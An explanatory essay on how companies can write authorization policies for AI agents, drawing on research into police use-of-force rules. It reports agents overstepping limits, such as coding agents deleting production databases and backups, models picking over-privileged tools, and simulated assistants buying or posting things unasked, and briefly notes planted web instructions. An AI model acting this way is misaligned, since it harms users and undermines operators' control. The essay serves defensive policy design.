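# Internal authorization policies for AI agents, and what police use-of-force rules show about them

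## What an authorization policy is, and why police rules are a useful comparison

An authorization policy is an organization's written rules on which actions are allowed, under what conditions and with whose approval. Companies need such policies for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools, for example by running commands, sending messages or moving money. The policies deal mainly with high-impact actions, which could cause harm that is serious or hard to undo. Police departments have long had similar rules on when officers may use force, and researchers have studied the effects of some of them.

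Deleting a production database, the live data a business runs on, is a high-impact action. In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder, Jeremy Crane, whose account Computing reported in *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single command to the company's cloud provider, Railway, erased the database and its backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The agent had been working on a routine task, so the deletion was an overreach, an action beyond what anyone had asked it to do. A month earlier, Nolan (2026) described a similar loss in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. In that case, the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website.

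### The parts of a policy

A policy for that deletion would have six parts. The scope lists the actions and agents the policy covers, in this case any command that erases live data or backups, whichever agent issues it. The standard is the test an action must meet. A company might require that an engineer has asked for that specific deletion and that there is a working backup the same command cannot erase. The approval requirement specifies who must agree beforehand, whether one person, several people in turn or an automated check. This part was missing at PocketOS, since Railway's interface carried out destructive commands without asking for confirmation, according to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*.

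The remaining parts apply once the agent has acted or tried to act. A record preserves what the agent attempted, who approved it and what happened. In a review, someone compares that record with the standard. The consequence is the response to a breach, such as withdrawing the agent's access to the database, retraining the engineer who set it up, or rewriting the rule.

*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) works out most of these parts for a fictional bank whose AI assistant explains bills and pays them. The assistant may read accounts and prepare payments freely, but the customer must approve each payment. The approval covers one exact payee, amount, currency and date, and any change requires a new approval. The bank's payment service checks the approval before money moves, and the agent has no credential that would let it bypass the check. The bank also keeps the agent's account of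 its actions separate from the record of what the payment system did, so an entry in the agent's log is not proof that a payment was sent until it matches the payment system's record. Cuneo and colleagues have not tested the framework on a real deployment, so it is a good illustration of a detailed policy but not evidence that such a policy reduces harm.

### How the law and department rules govern police force

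In the United States, the Constitution sets a minimum standard for police force, and state statutes and department policies may add stricter limits. The constitutional test comes from the Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Graham v. Connor*. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, hurried out of a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, during an insulin reaction. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in, and by the end of the encounter Graham had a broken foot and other injuries. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court held that force during an arrest or stop must be "objectively reasonable" under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures. Judges apply the test from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and disregard the actual officer's motives.

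In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court decided how much of an encounter courts must consider when they apply the test. An officer near Houston had stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When the car began to move, the officer jumped onto its doorsill. He began firing two seconds later and killed Barnes. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and found the shooting lawful. The justices unanimously rejected that approach and held that a court must weigh all the relevant circumstances, including what led up to the shooting. They did not decide whether an officer's own role in creating the danger counts against him.

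Reasonableness in this sense determines whether an officer is liable after the event. It gives officers little guidance beforehand, and departments can set stricter rules. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice, in *Authorization and Standard for the Use of Force*, argues that departments should treat the constitutional test as a floor. Its model policy requires officers to try the available non-force options first, and then allows only the minimum force needed for a lawful objective, in proportion to the threat. Many departments have adopted parts of this approach. When the center collected the policies of the 100 largest US cities in 2023, 48% of the departments had some version of a rule that force must be necessary as well as reasonable, and 79% required officers to try to calm a situation before using force.

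### Why reformers turned to internal rules

Criminal law has rarely been applied to police shootings. Fyfe (1978), in *Administrative Interventions Upon Police Shooting Discretion*, gathered several explanations. Often the only civilian witness is the person who was shot, and if that person dies, the court is likely to hear only the police version. Criminal intent is hard to prove. Elected prosecutors need the cooperation of the police, and they answer to voters who may prioritize "law and order".

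Philip Stinson, a criminologist at Bowling Green State University, counts the officers charged over fatal on-duty shootings. *On-Duty Shootings*, by Stinson and Wentzlof, lists 104 nonfederal officers charged with murder or manslaughter between the start of 2005 and June 2019. By November 2025 the total was 211, Illinois Times reported, against 900 to 1,300 fatal on-duty shootings a year. That is roughly one charged officer for every hundred shootings. Charges rose from about seven a year in the earlier period to about seventeen a year since, although some of the increase may be older cases added late. Convictions have not become more likely, with 44% of concluded cases ending in conviction by 2019 and 43% by 2025. Only 11 officers were convicted of murder in the whole period. In Philadelphia, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) counted ten officers charged over on-duty killings in 50 years.

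Stinson assumes that in most of the uncharged cases investigators found the shooting legally justified, so these figures should not be read as a count of unpunished crimes. He adds, though, that until about 2013 investigators seldom looked closely. A shooting can also be lawful and still avoidable, and the criminal courts don't help a department reduce shootings of that kind.

So reformers turned to rules that departments write and enforce themselves. A presidential commission argued for such rules in 1967, and the American Bar Association did so in 1973. An internal rule can be stricter than the statute, and a department can enforce it without a jury or proof of criminal intent. For example, after New York City's department tightened its shooting rule in 1972, its review board could find that a shot was legal but against policy, and recommend discipline. But Fyfe cites a 1977 study that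 found that department standards varied widely and that many were vague or contradicted themselves.

Many police departments also restricted deadly force before their state legislatures did. Under the old common-law rule, an officer could shoot any fleeing felon who would otherwise escape. A Memphis officer shot Edward Garner, who was 15 and unarmed, as he climbed a fence after a burglary, and Tennessee's statute allowed it. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that police may not use deadly force to stop a suspect who poses no immediate threat to the officer and no threat to others. The Court based part of its reasoning on existing department policies. About 19 states still had the common-law rule in their statutes, but only 7.5% of department and municipal policies explicitly allowed deadly force against any felon, while 86.8% explicitly did not. The FBI and the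 New York police had gone as far as adopting a defense-of-life rule, which permits shooting only to protect someone from death or serious injury. These percentages describe written policies, not how well officers followed them.

### What officers and AI agents have in common

Police officers and AI agents both exercise power on someone else's behalf. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a study of how the law on people who act for others might apply to AI, points out that a power delegated for a limited purpose can be used for many others. Instructions also cannot cover every case. A user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform has not told it which platform to use, what to sell or which customers to approach. The agent has to make those decisions, much as an officer on a call has to judge what the situation requires. Tighter instructions reduce this discretion,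 but they also reduce the benefit of delegating the work.

The pattern of harm is similar too. Most police encounters and agent actions end without serious damage, but a few cause irreversible damage. A killing is far graver than a lost database, but losing a database can still hurt people who had no part in the decision. PocketOS's customers lost reservations and records, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). A company that runs agents can also change its own rules without waiting for a legislature, as a police department can.

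### Where they differ

Agents can take far more actions than police officers in the same time. A single action is not necessarily faster, since the officer in *Barnes* fired within two seconds and the deletion at PocketOS took nine. But an agent can issue commands without rest, a company can run many copies of it at once, and some agents start other agents to help with a task. An approval rule that a police sergeant could manage may therefore overwhelm the person who has to approve an agent's actions.

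A company can also stop an agent's action before it takes effect by putting a permission layer between the agent and its tools. This is software that allows, blocks or holds each action. Police departments can't do the same with a shooting, because no supervisor can stop the shot once an officer decides to fire, so they depend on training beforehand and review afterward. Cuneo and colleagues point out that software filters that look for suspicious behavior will miss some of it. They recommend that, where feasible, the most important prohibitions should not depend on how the agent interprets them.

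Punishment is less effective with AI agents than with police officers. Officers may hold back because they could lose pay, a career or their liberty. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that "robots don't necessarily care about money." Developers might be able to make an agent care about its own resources, but its interests would then compete with its user's. Agents also often do harm because they are not competent at an unfamiliar task, and a penalty does not make them better at it. A breach therefore has to lead to something else, such as narrower permissions for the agent or consequences for the people who deployed it.

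The last difference concerns evidence. Much of what a department learns about a shooting comes from the officers who were there, and their accounts can change. After an Illinois deputy, Sean Grayson, killed Sonya Massey in her home in 2024, a second deputy wrote that he too had feared the pot of hot water she was holding. Weeks later he told investigators that he had instead feared Grayson's behavior. Software can log every command an agent issues, with its time and result, so the record does not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. Reasons are harder to record. An agent can explain what it did, but whether such explanations are accurate is still an open scientific question.

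### Two kinds of study

Researchers have evaluated police rules mainly in two ways. A before-and-after study compares one department's record before and after it changed a rule. The city and most of the officers stay the same, which rules out many other explanations, but crime, staffing and leadership may change at the same time. A department may also change a rule after an unusually bad year, when some improvement was likely anyway. A cross-agency comparison compares harm rates in departments with and without a rule. Because it covers many places, one city's history matters less. But departments choose their rules, and one that chooses a strict rule may also have better training or a more cautious chief. Neither design alone can prove that a rule caused a difference in harm, and because deaths are rare, a small study of either kind can miss a real effect.

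Fyfe's study of the New York change shows how much evaluating a rule depends on the records. He had only 19 months of data from before the new rule, because earlier reports were too incomplete to use. He also found that after the department banned warning shots, far more officers reported that they had tripped on a curb while chasing a suspect and fired into the air by accident. Fyfe concluded that officers had probably kept firing warning shots but reported them as accidents, so he tried to use only measures that such reporting could not easily distort.

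## Deciding which actions need authorization

AI agents act too often for people to approve everything, and most of their mistakes are easy to fix. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by customers' agents) and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. A policy therefore has to identify the small share of actions that need approval. If it does this badly, it will miss dangerous actions or overwhelm approvers with harmless ones.

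At a hypothetical payments company, AI agents take 50,000 actions a week. Most are routine, such as looking up an invoice. Only 100, or 0.2%, are high-impact: 40 large payments, 30 deletions of production data, 20 grants of system access and 10 bulk messages to customers. A careful manager who examined all 100 would refuse 2. The authorization policy has to include all 100 in its scope and then provide a way to identify the 2 that should be refused.

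### Estimating the harm from each kind of action

The company can start by listing every kind of action its agents can take, including those they have never taken. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, separates tools that work in a narrow setting from general ones such as a web browser. An agent with a browser can do almost anything a person can do at a computer. For that agent, the company has to list outcomes, such as money leaving an account, because a list of tools would show very little about what the agent can do.

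For each kind of action, the company then estimates how many its agents take in a week, what share goes wrong and what an average mistake costs, including the cost to customers. Multiplying the three gives an expected weekly loss. Suppose the invented company's agents edit customer notes 5,000 times a week and get 1 edit in 100 wrong, and each mistake takes $5 of staff time to fix. Those 50 mistakes cost $250 a week. Suppose the agents also make 30 production deletions a week, of which 1 in 300 is wrong, and each wrong deletion costs $100,000. A wrong deletion happens only about every ten weeks, but the expected loss is $10,000 a week.

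Rare actions leave little data for such estimates. Even if the agents made 1,560 deletions in a year without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 520, by a common statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). At $100,000 a mistake, errors at that rate would cost nearly $6,000 a week on average, so a year without mistakes is a poor reason to leave deletions out of the policy.

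Past error rates are also a poor guide to deliberate attacks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore asks separately whether an adversary can shape the information an agent acts on. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats access to the open web as a factor that makes harm more likely, since a web page can contain instructions planted by an attacker. Cuneo and colleagues recommend writing a scenario for each risk, with its cause, likelihood, consequence and the people it would affect. They do not let the resulting score alone decide how independently an agent may act.

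### A warning from chokehold bans

The same arithmetic limits what a narrow rule can achieve. After the Black Lives Matter protests, many US jurisdictions banned chokeholds. Kim, Solomon and Feldman, in *Police Violence Has Not Declined Despite Black Lives Matter-Era Policy Changes*, found that an average of 5 police killings a year involved chokeholds in 2012 and 2013, before such restrictions were widespread. If police kill about 1,000 people a year, that is 0.5%. A ban that every officer obeyed could directly prevent about five deaths in a thousand, and fewer if officers turned to other dangerous force instead. (Whether killings fell where cities banned neck restraints is a separate question, which depends on before-and-after data.)

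Kim and colleagues still support the bans because chokeholds are highly dangerous. The death count also leaves out people who survived with injuries. A rule against a rare action can be right even if it does little to reduce total deaths, but a department that expects more from it may neglect the kinds of force that cause most deaths.

A company could make the same mistake after reading about PocketOS. It might ban the exact command that erased the startup's database, even if its own largest losses come from payments. Its agents could also still erase the same data with a different command. A rule against any action that erases production data is harder to get around than a ban on one command.

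### Whether anyone can undo the action

If someone can fully reverse an action, the loss is the time it takes to reverse it. But many actions that look reversible are not. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a complete record of the earlier state, whoever the agent acts for must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A deleted public post fails the third condition, because its readers may remember it.

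One study sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. About 62% had no effect on anything outside the agent, and 21.5% were irreversible. The irreversible share is far above the 0.8% in Anthropic's data, partly because the study counted available tools, while Anthropic counted how often agents used them. Also, nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering, where agents make many small edits. The study's labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help, his rating matched the draft label for 75 and was more severe for 67.

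Their experiments also show why an undo command is not enough. In one, an agent edited a file, someone else edited it afterward, and the researchers then restored the saved original, which erased the later edit every time. In another, deleting a table the agent had added to a database also deleted a row that someone had later added to it.

The invented company's four kinds of high-impact action all fail at least one of the three conditions, or can easily do so:

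| Action | Number a week | Can the company undo it? | Outsiders it may harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large payment | 40 | Only if the recipient or a bank returns the money | The customer whose money it was |
| Production deletion | 30 | Only with a complete backup that the deletion did not erase | Customers who rely on the data |
| Permission grant | 20 | It can withdraw the permission, but not what someone did with it | People whose data the grant exposed |
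| Bulk customer message | 10 | No | Everyone who received it |

To decide which actions need authorization, the company has to consider how bad an action's result would be as well as whether it could be reversed. If 0.8% of the company's actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, that would be 400 a week, four times its number of high-impact actions. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and one mistaken email seldom does serious harm.

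### Three ways to class actions

Some schemes classify actions by consequence, such as spending money, sending messages, deleting data or reading private information. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve classes for financial firms. They rise from reading and analysis, through contacting outsiders, to moving funds, changing access and creating other agents. For each agent, the firm states which classes it permits and prohibits. These classes correspond to permissions that banks' systems already control, so a reviewer can compare the stated limits with what the agent's credentials allow.

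Broad classes of action need further detail, since a $10 refund and a $10 million transfer both move funds. Agents can also work together to do something that none of them is authorized to do alone. In an example from Hsu and colleagues, one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a transaction and a third submits it. A policy applied to each agent separately would miss the combined action.

An agent that reads private data can later leak it, even though reading changes nothing. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with recordings of earlier agent experiments, in which they could link 29 successful attacks to a specific action. A rule that paused the agent only before it changed something would have paused it at 18 of those actions. A second rule, which also paused the agent if it contacted an unapproved outside address after reading data, would have paused it at all 29. The 11 additional actions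 were all caught because the rule treated a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule added only nine pauses, for a total of 1,904. The recordings come from a single older model, and they don't show whether a person would have refused the action once the agent paused.

Another kind of scheme classifies agents by autonomy, or how much they do without a person. Hsu and colleagues' scale has five tiers. In the lowest, the agent can only read and suggest. In the middle tier, it carries out a task, but a person approves every material action. In the highest, it acts without approval, and software blocks any action outside its limits.

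Autonomy describes how closely people supervise an agent, which is a poor guide to how much harm an action could do. Anthropic had Claude score autonomy and risk from 1 to 10. Agents that sent meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Requests to move reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk, although some of the riskiest requests may have been tests. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between whether a person must approve an action, which a company chooses, and whether anyone can undo it, which doesn't depend on that choice. So it makes sense to classify actions by consequence and reversibility before setting the level of autonomy.

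Dayos, a business software company, followed roughly that order when it gave its internal IT requests to an agent. According to IMDA, Dayos scored each type of request by how severe a mistake would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software to live systems.

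Dayos questionably puts access requests in the safest group, rating them low in severity and fully reversible. Someone given access by mistake may copy data before the company withdraws it. The case study gives no error rates, so it illustrates the method without showing that the tiers are set correctly.

### When to shoot and when to carry a gun

All of these schemes help a company decide when an agent may take an action that it is able to take. The company can also remove that ability. Research on police guns suggests that the two kinds of rule have different effects.

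*Assessing the Impact of Administrative Policy on Use of Deadly Force* (White, 2000) examines shootings by Philadelphia police officers. The department abolished its restrictive shooting policy in 1974. In 1980 a new commissioner restored essentially the same rules, which allowed officers to shoot in defense of life and, as a last resort, to stop certain fleeing felons. White compared 643 shootings from 1970 to 1978 with 164 from 1987 to 1992, counting only those that injured or killed someone because the early records often omitted the others.

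He called a shooting elective if the suspect had no weapon, even if the suspect had attacked someone with bare hands. If the suspect had attacked with a gun, knife or other weapon, the shooting was non-elective. He also separated on-duty from off-duty officers. The shooting rules applied to both groups, but in both periods the department gave off-duty officers no instructions on when to carry a gun or step into an incident.

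| Yearly shootings per 1,000 officers | 1970–78 | 1987–92 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On duty, elective | 2.8 | 0.5 | −82% |
| On duty, non-elective | 5.0 | 2.8 | −44% |
| Off duty, elective | 0.7 | 0.2 | −71% |
| Off duty, non-elective | 1.1 | 0.9 | −18% |

The overall rate fell from 9.7 to 4.4. Elective shootings fell most, as expected from a rule aimed at them, and fell sharply in both groups. Off-duty shootings of armed attackers hardly changed. White suggests that a rule on when to shoot comes too late for many off-duty incidents, because the officer has already brought a gun and chosen to get involved. Off-duty officers were alone in 91% of their shootings, compared with 34% for on-duty officers, and most had no police radio to call for help. He concludes that departments may also need rules on when officers carry guns.

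In one of White's cases, a robber with a knife approached an off-duty officer at a cash machine. The officer handed over the money, and the robber left without hurting anyone. The officer then shot him as he fled. White's method counts the shooting as non-elective because the robber had a knife, even though the danger had passed. His categories are therefore only a rough guide to whether a shooting was necessary.

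The evidence for carry rules is indirect. Philadelphia had no such rule in either period, so White could not test one, and he calls his findings "far from definitive." There were only 42 off-duty shootings in the later period, 9 of them elective. It is also hard to attribute the large overall drop to the shooting rule alone, because the city had a new mayor and police leadership, the early period includes years when the old policy was still in force on paper, and White could not find records for 1979 to 1986. A carry rule also has a drawback, since an officer without a gun can't use one when it is needed.

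### Withholding tools from agents

Withholding a tool or credential from an AI agent is the equivalent of a carry rule. An agent without a credential for deleting data at Railway could not have erased PocketOS's database, even if it had decided to. A rule on use leaves the agent with the tool but sets conditions, such as a payment limit or a manager's approval. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every tool an agent can see as authority it already holds, and proposes showing it high-risk tools only when the task requires them.

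Many agents have far more access than they need, because they inherit credentials that companies created for people. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a software vendor's finding that accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also gives an example from GitHub, a site where programmers store code. An agent with a common type of GitHub access token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach.

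Agents also use powerful tools when weaker ones would do. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three limited tools and three with broader powers, and any of the six could complete it. Six of the models chose a broader tool more than 30% of the time, while three, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, did so less than 10% of the time. Models were more likely to choose a broader tool after a limited one failed. GPT-5.2 chose a broader tool first in 5 tasks, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The failures were temporary faults that the researchers introduced, such as connection errors, so the agent could have tried another limited tool. Newer models may do better, but the differences between models are wide enough that a company should test the one it uses.

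Yang and colleagues found that instructions in the prompt reduced this behavior only modestly once tools began to fail. That supports IMDA's advice to block a tool outright rather than tell the agent not to use it. An organization can also restrict a tool without blocking it entirely. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes limiting which tools the agent can see, allowing a tool only when the current step needs it, and restricting which recipient or amount the agent may enter. Other limits cover how much data a tool returns and how much authority an agent may pass to another. A permission layer can enforce limits like these on each action.

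Withholding a tool prevents an agent from doing legitimate work that requires it, so someone must step in or grant access. The invented company can limit this problem by matching tools to jobs. An agent that answers customers' questions doesn't need to make payments or delete production data, so the company loses little by withholding both abilities. The agent that pays suppliers must be able to send money, much as an officer on duty must carry a gun, so the company must set rules for that agent's large payments.

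## How strict and how specific to make the rule

For each action that needs authorization, a company must decide how strict to make the rule (how much it forbids) and how specific (how exactly it describes what it forbids). A rule can be strict without being specific. For example, "Delete production data only when this is essential" forbids most deletions, but someone still has to decide which ones are essential. Most of the police evidence concerns strictness, while recent experiments with AI agents show more about wording.

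### New York's 1972 shooting rule

Until August 1972, New York City's police could shoot whenever state law allowed it, which was to defend life or to arrest someone for certain violent felonies. The department then issued Temporary Operating Procedure 237 (T.O.P. 237), which set five further limits:

- Officers must use the minimum force that will accomplish their task, and must try every other reasonable means before firing.
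- They may not fire where they could endanger innocent people.
- They may not fire warning shots.
- They may not fire to summon help, unless an officer's safety is in danger.
- They may not fire at or from a moving vehicle, unless the people in the other vehicle are using deadly force by some means other than the vehicle itself.

Fyfe analyzed 3,827 reports from officers who fired their guns between 1971 and 1975. He split the reports at August 18, 1972, when the rule took effect, and calculated weekly averages of reports, deaths and injuries for each period.

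| Weekly average | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Officers who fired, for any reason | 18.4 | 12.9 |
| Officers who fired to defend life | 11.9 | 9.0 |
| Officers who fired to stop a crime or an escape | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Officer injuries in the line of duty | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Officer deaths in the line of duty | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| People whom police wounded | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| People whom police killed | 1.6 | 1.0 |

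The number of officers who fired fell by 30%. Shootings to stop a crime or an escape, which usually involved a fleeing suspect, fell by 85%. In both periods, about 70% of the people in these incidents were unhurt and 9% died, so deaths fell because there were fewer shootings.

Warning shots account for part of the drop. When Fyfe left out officers who had fired only warning shots, shootings to stop a crime or an escape fell from 2.0 to 0.5 a week, and shootings to defend life fell from 10.6 to 8.7. Together, these shootings fell by about a quarter. This smaller drop is the safer estimate because officers probably kept firing some warning shots and reported them as accidents.

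The police union had objected that the rule would endanger officers, according to John Timoney, then a young officer in the Bronx and later the head of police departments in Philadelphia and Miami. The Police Executive Research Forum quotes his account in a report on shooting at vehicles (PERF (2020)). Fyfe's figures don't support the union's prediction, since officer deaths and injuries both fell. But the figures don't show that the rule protected officers, because a radical group, the Black Liberation Army, made most of its attempts to assassinate police officers before the rule took effect.

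### How much of the fall the rule explains

Fyfe's 19 months of earlier data ended close to a peak. In May and June 1972, 210 officers fired their guns, the highest two-month total in the five years, so some fall was likely anyway.

Comparing later years with 1971 avoids measuring from the 1972 peak. Police reported 630 shooting incidents in 1971, 803 in 1972 and 574 in 1973. (Timoney gives higher totals for 1972 and 1973, with a similar fall between them.) The 1973 total is 29% below that of 1972 but only 9% below that of 1971, so a return to normal may account for much of the immediate drop. But it doesn't explain the continued fall to 448 incidents in 1975, which was 29% below 1971 even though arrests for violent felonies had risen by 30% and homicides by 12%.

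The rule's effect is harder to separate from the effect of enforcement, because T.O.P. 237 also created the Firearms Discharge Review Board, which examined every shot an officer fired. A year later the department clarified the rule and added local review boards, and shootings fell again for about six months. Together, the rule and the reviews probably reduced shootings, especially of people running away, but Fyfe's study can't show what the five provisions would have achieved if nobody had checked whether officers followed them.

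### Stricter rules in other places

The Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Tennessee v. Garner* tightened the rules on police shootings in many states at once. *The Influence of the Garner Decision on Police Use of Deadly Force* (Tennenbaum, 1994) describes four kinds of rule that existed before it. The loosest let officers shoot any fleeing felon, and the strictest, the defense-of-life rule, let them shoot only to protect life. Between these, some states listed the felonies that justified shooting, such as murder and armed robbery. Others followed a model code that allowed shooting only if the crime involved deadly force and the suspect posed a substantial risk of death or serious harm if not caught promptly.

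Tennenbaum used the reports that police departments sent to the FBI from 1976 to 1988, which recorded 4,733 killings by police. The monthly average had barely changed in the years before the decision, but fell 16% after it, from 29.4 to 24.7. Criminal homicides did not fall significantly, so a general decline in violence is an unlikely explanation.

Police killings fell by 24% in the states whose laws the decision made unconstitutional, and by 13% in the others. Tennenbaum thinks the decision prompted departments everywhere to go further than the law required. Memphis, for example, already complied with the decision, but afterward it told officers to shoot only as a last resort to protect life. Something else may have reduced police killings across the country, in which case only the 11-point gap between the two groups of states is evidence of the decision's effect. The reports were also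 voluntary, and officers may have described shootings differently once the law changed.

Strictness also seems to matter for force short of shooting. *Police Use of Less Lethal Force* (Terrill and Paoline, 2017) compared 3,340 incidents in three agencies with policies of differing strictness. Officers under the most restrictive policy used force less readily than the others. With only three agencies, other differences between them could explain the pattern. But the New York, *Garner* and three-agency studies have different weaknesses, and stricter rules were associated with less force in all of them.

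### Precise rules and broad standards

Legal scholars distinguish between a rule, which settles in advance what is allowed, and a standard, which states a test and leaves someone to apply it. T.O.P. 237 contained both. An officer can tell whether a shot is a warning shot without using judgment, but needs judgment to decide whether "every other reasonable means" has failed. Experts can also disagree about what a standard allows. The Court in *Garner* allowed police to shoot a fleeing suspect who poses a "significant threat" of death or serious injury. According to Tennenbaum, some commentators thought the ruling gave many felony suspects a right to run, while others thought it allowed deadly force only to protect life.

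The payments company from the earlier examples could write its rule for the agent that pays suppliers in either form:

- **As a precise rule:** The agent may pay up to $10,000 if the invoice matches a purchase order and the supplier's bank account has been on file for at least 30 days. A finance manager must approve every other payment.
- **As a broad standard:** The agent may make routine payments to suppliers. A finance manager must approve any payment that is unusually large or looks suspicious.

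Software can check the precise rule before money moves, and two reviewers should agree on whether the same payment complied. But the rule will sometimes produce the wrong result. It allows a $9,900 payment to a fraudster whose account has been on file for 31 days, and holds up a $10,050 payment to a supplier the company has used for years. The standard could get both cases right if whoever applies it has good judgment. In practice the agent would apply the standard first, because the agent has to decide which payments look suspicious enough to send to the manager.

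People can also work around an exact threshold. *EAIR* (2026), a test of how agents in a company interact, includes customer service agents that are each allowed to issue credits of up to $20. A simulated customer asks different agents for compensation and doesn't mention earlier payouts. Five $20 credits total $100, though each is within the limit. The payments company would face the same problem if someone split a $30,000 invoice into four, so it also needs a limit on the total paid to each supplier over a week or month.

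Precise rules also need updating. New York's ban on shooting at vehicles applied even if the driver was using the vehicle as a weapon. PERF recommended a similar ban to all departments in 2016. After attackers drove trucks into crowds in Nice and New York, PERF added an exception for a driver who is attempting mass killing in an apparent terrorist attack.

A rule also fails if the facts it depends on aren't available when it is applied. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies agents that take a reasonable-looking action but break an organization's policy because they lack the relevant facts. The 30-day condition works only if the agent, or the permission layer that checks its actions, has access to the date the company added the account.

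A precise rule takes more work to write than a standard, but a standard requires a judgment every time it applies. Because agents act so often, it makes sense for a company to write precise rules for the common cases and have a person decide the rest. The example rule does this by requiring approval for "every other payment".

### Rules that leave the decision open

A rule can state clearly when an agent must ask and still leave the important decision open. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how this works with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the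 user was traveling.

Yan compared three permission designs. In the first, participants approved or refused every action. In the second, an AI model let 8 actions through and asked the participant about the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach. In the third, participants wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

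| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Share of overreach prompts that users approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time, counting the time spent writing them.

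The protection was weak mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They chose "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under user-written rules, and the other 15 ran automatically. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions, and they later approved 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had said the assistant should never take.

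Both actions that read private information were overreach, so a rule of "never" would have blocked them without stopping any required work. Yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for that category, and only 10 chose "never". Keeping the choice open was understandable, since they couldn't know which actions would come up. In the other three categories, "never" would also have stopped required work, and participants' rules blocked 11 required actions in all.

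The study doesn't show why people approved more overreach under their own rules. Participants in that group saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask", so their approval rate isn't directly comparable with the other groups' rates. The four categories were broad, the day was simulated, and no real money was at stake. Yan also added participants to the user-written group after the initial random assignment, to even out the group sizes. In the original random sample alone, the gap with action-by-action approval was slightly larger, at 25.0 points.

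Staff who write a company's policy will know more about its systems than Yan's participants knew about the simulated day. But they could make the same choice by sending every high-impact action to a manager, which would leave open what the manager should decide. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one known recipient while still asking about new ones. The payments company could similarly allow small payments to established suppliers, forbid payments to any account that fails a fraud check, and send only the cases in between to a manager.

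### Whether agents follow written rules

Police studies measure how officers behave once a rule is in force. Researchers can test this directly in AI agents by giving an agent a written policy and a task that creates an incentive to break it. The results so far are a reason not to rely on a written policy alone.

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 65 office tasks in simulated companies, each with its own handbook of 20 to 124 pages. Each task had about 13 requirements, and an agent passed only if it met all of them. The best of 30 model configurations, which used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of trials, and most of the other leading ones passed less than 25%. Many failures were narrow, since allowing one missed requirement roughly doubled the best models' scores. Most requirements concerned work the agent had to do, so these figures don't measure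 how often agents took forbidden actions. But some of the mistakes would defeat an authorization policy, such as following a plausible request from someone who had no authority to make it, or carrying out a required check and then ignoring the result.

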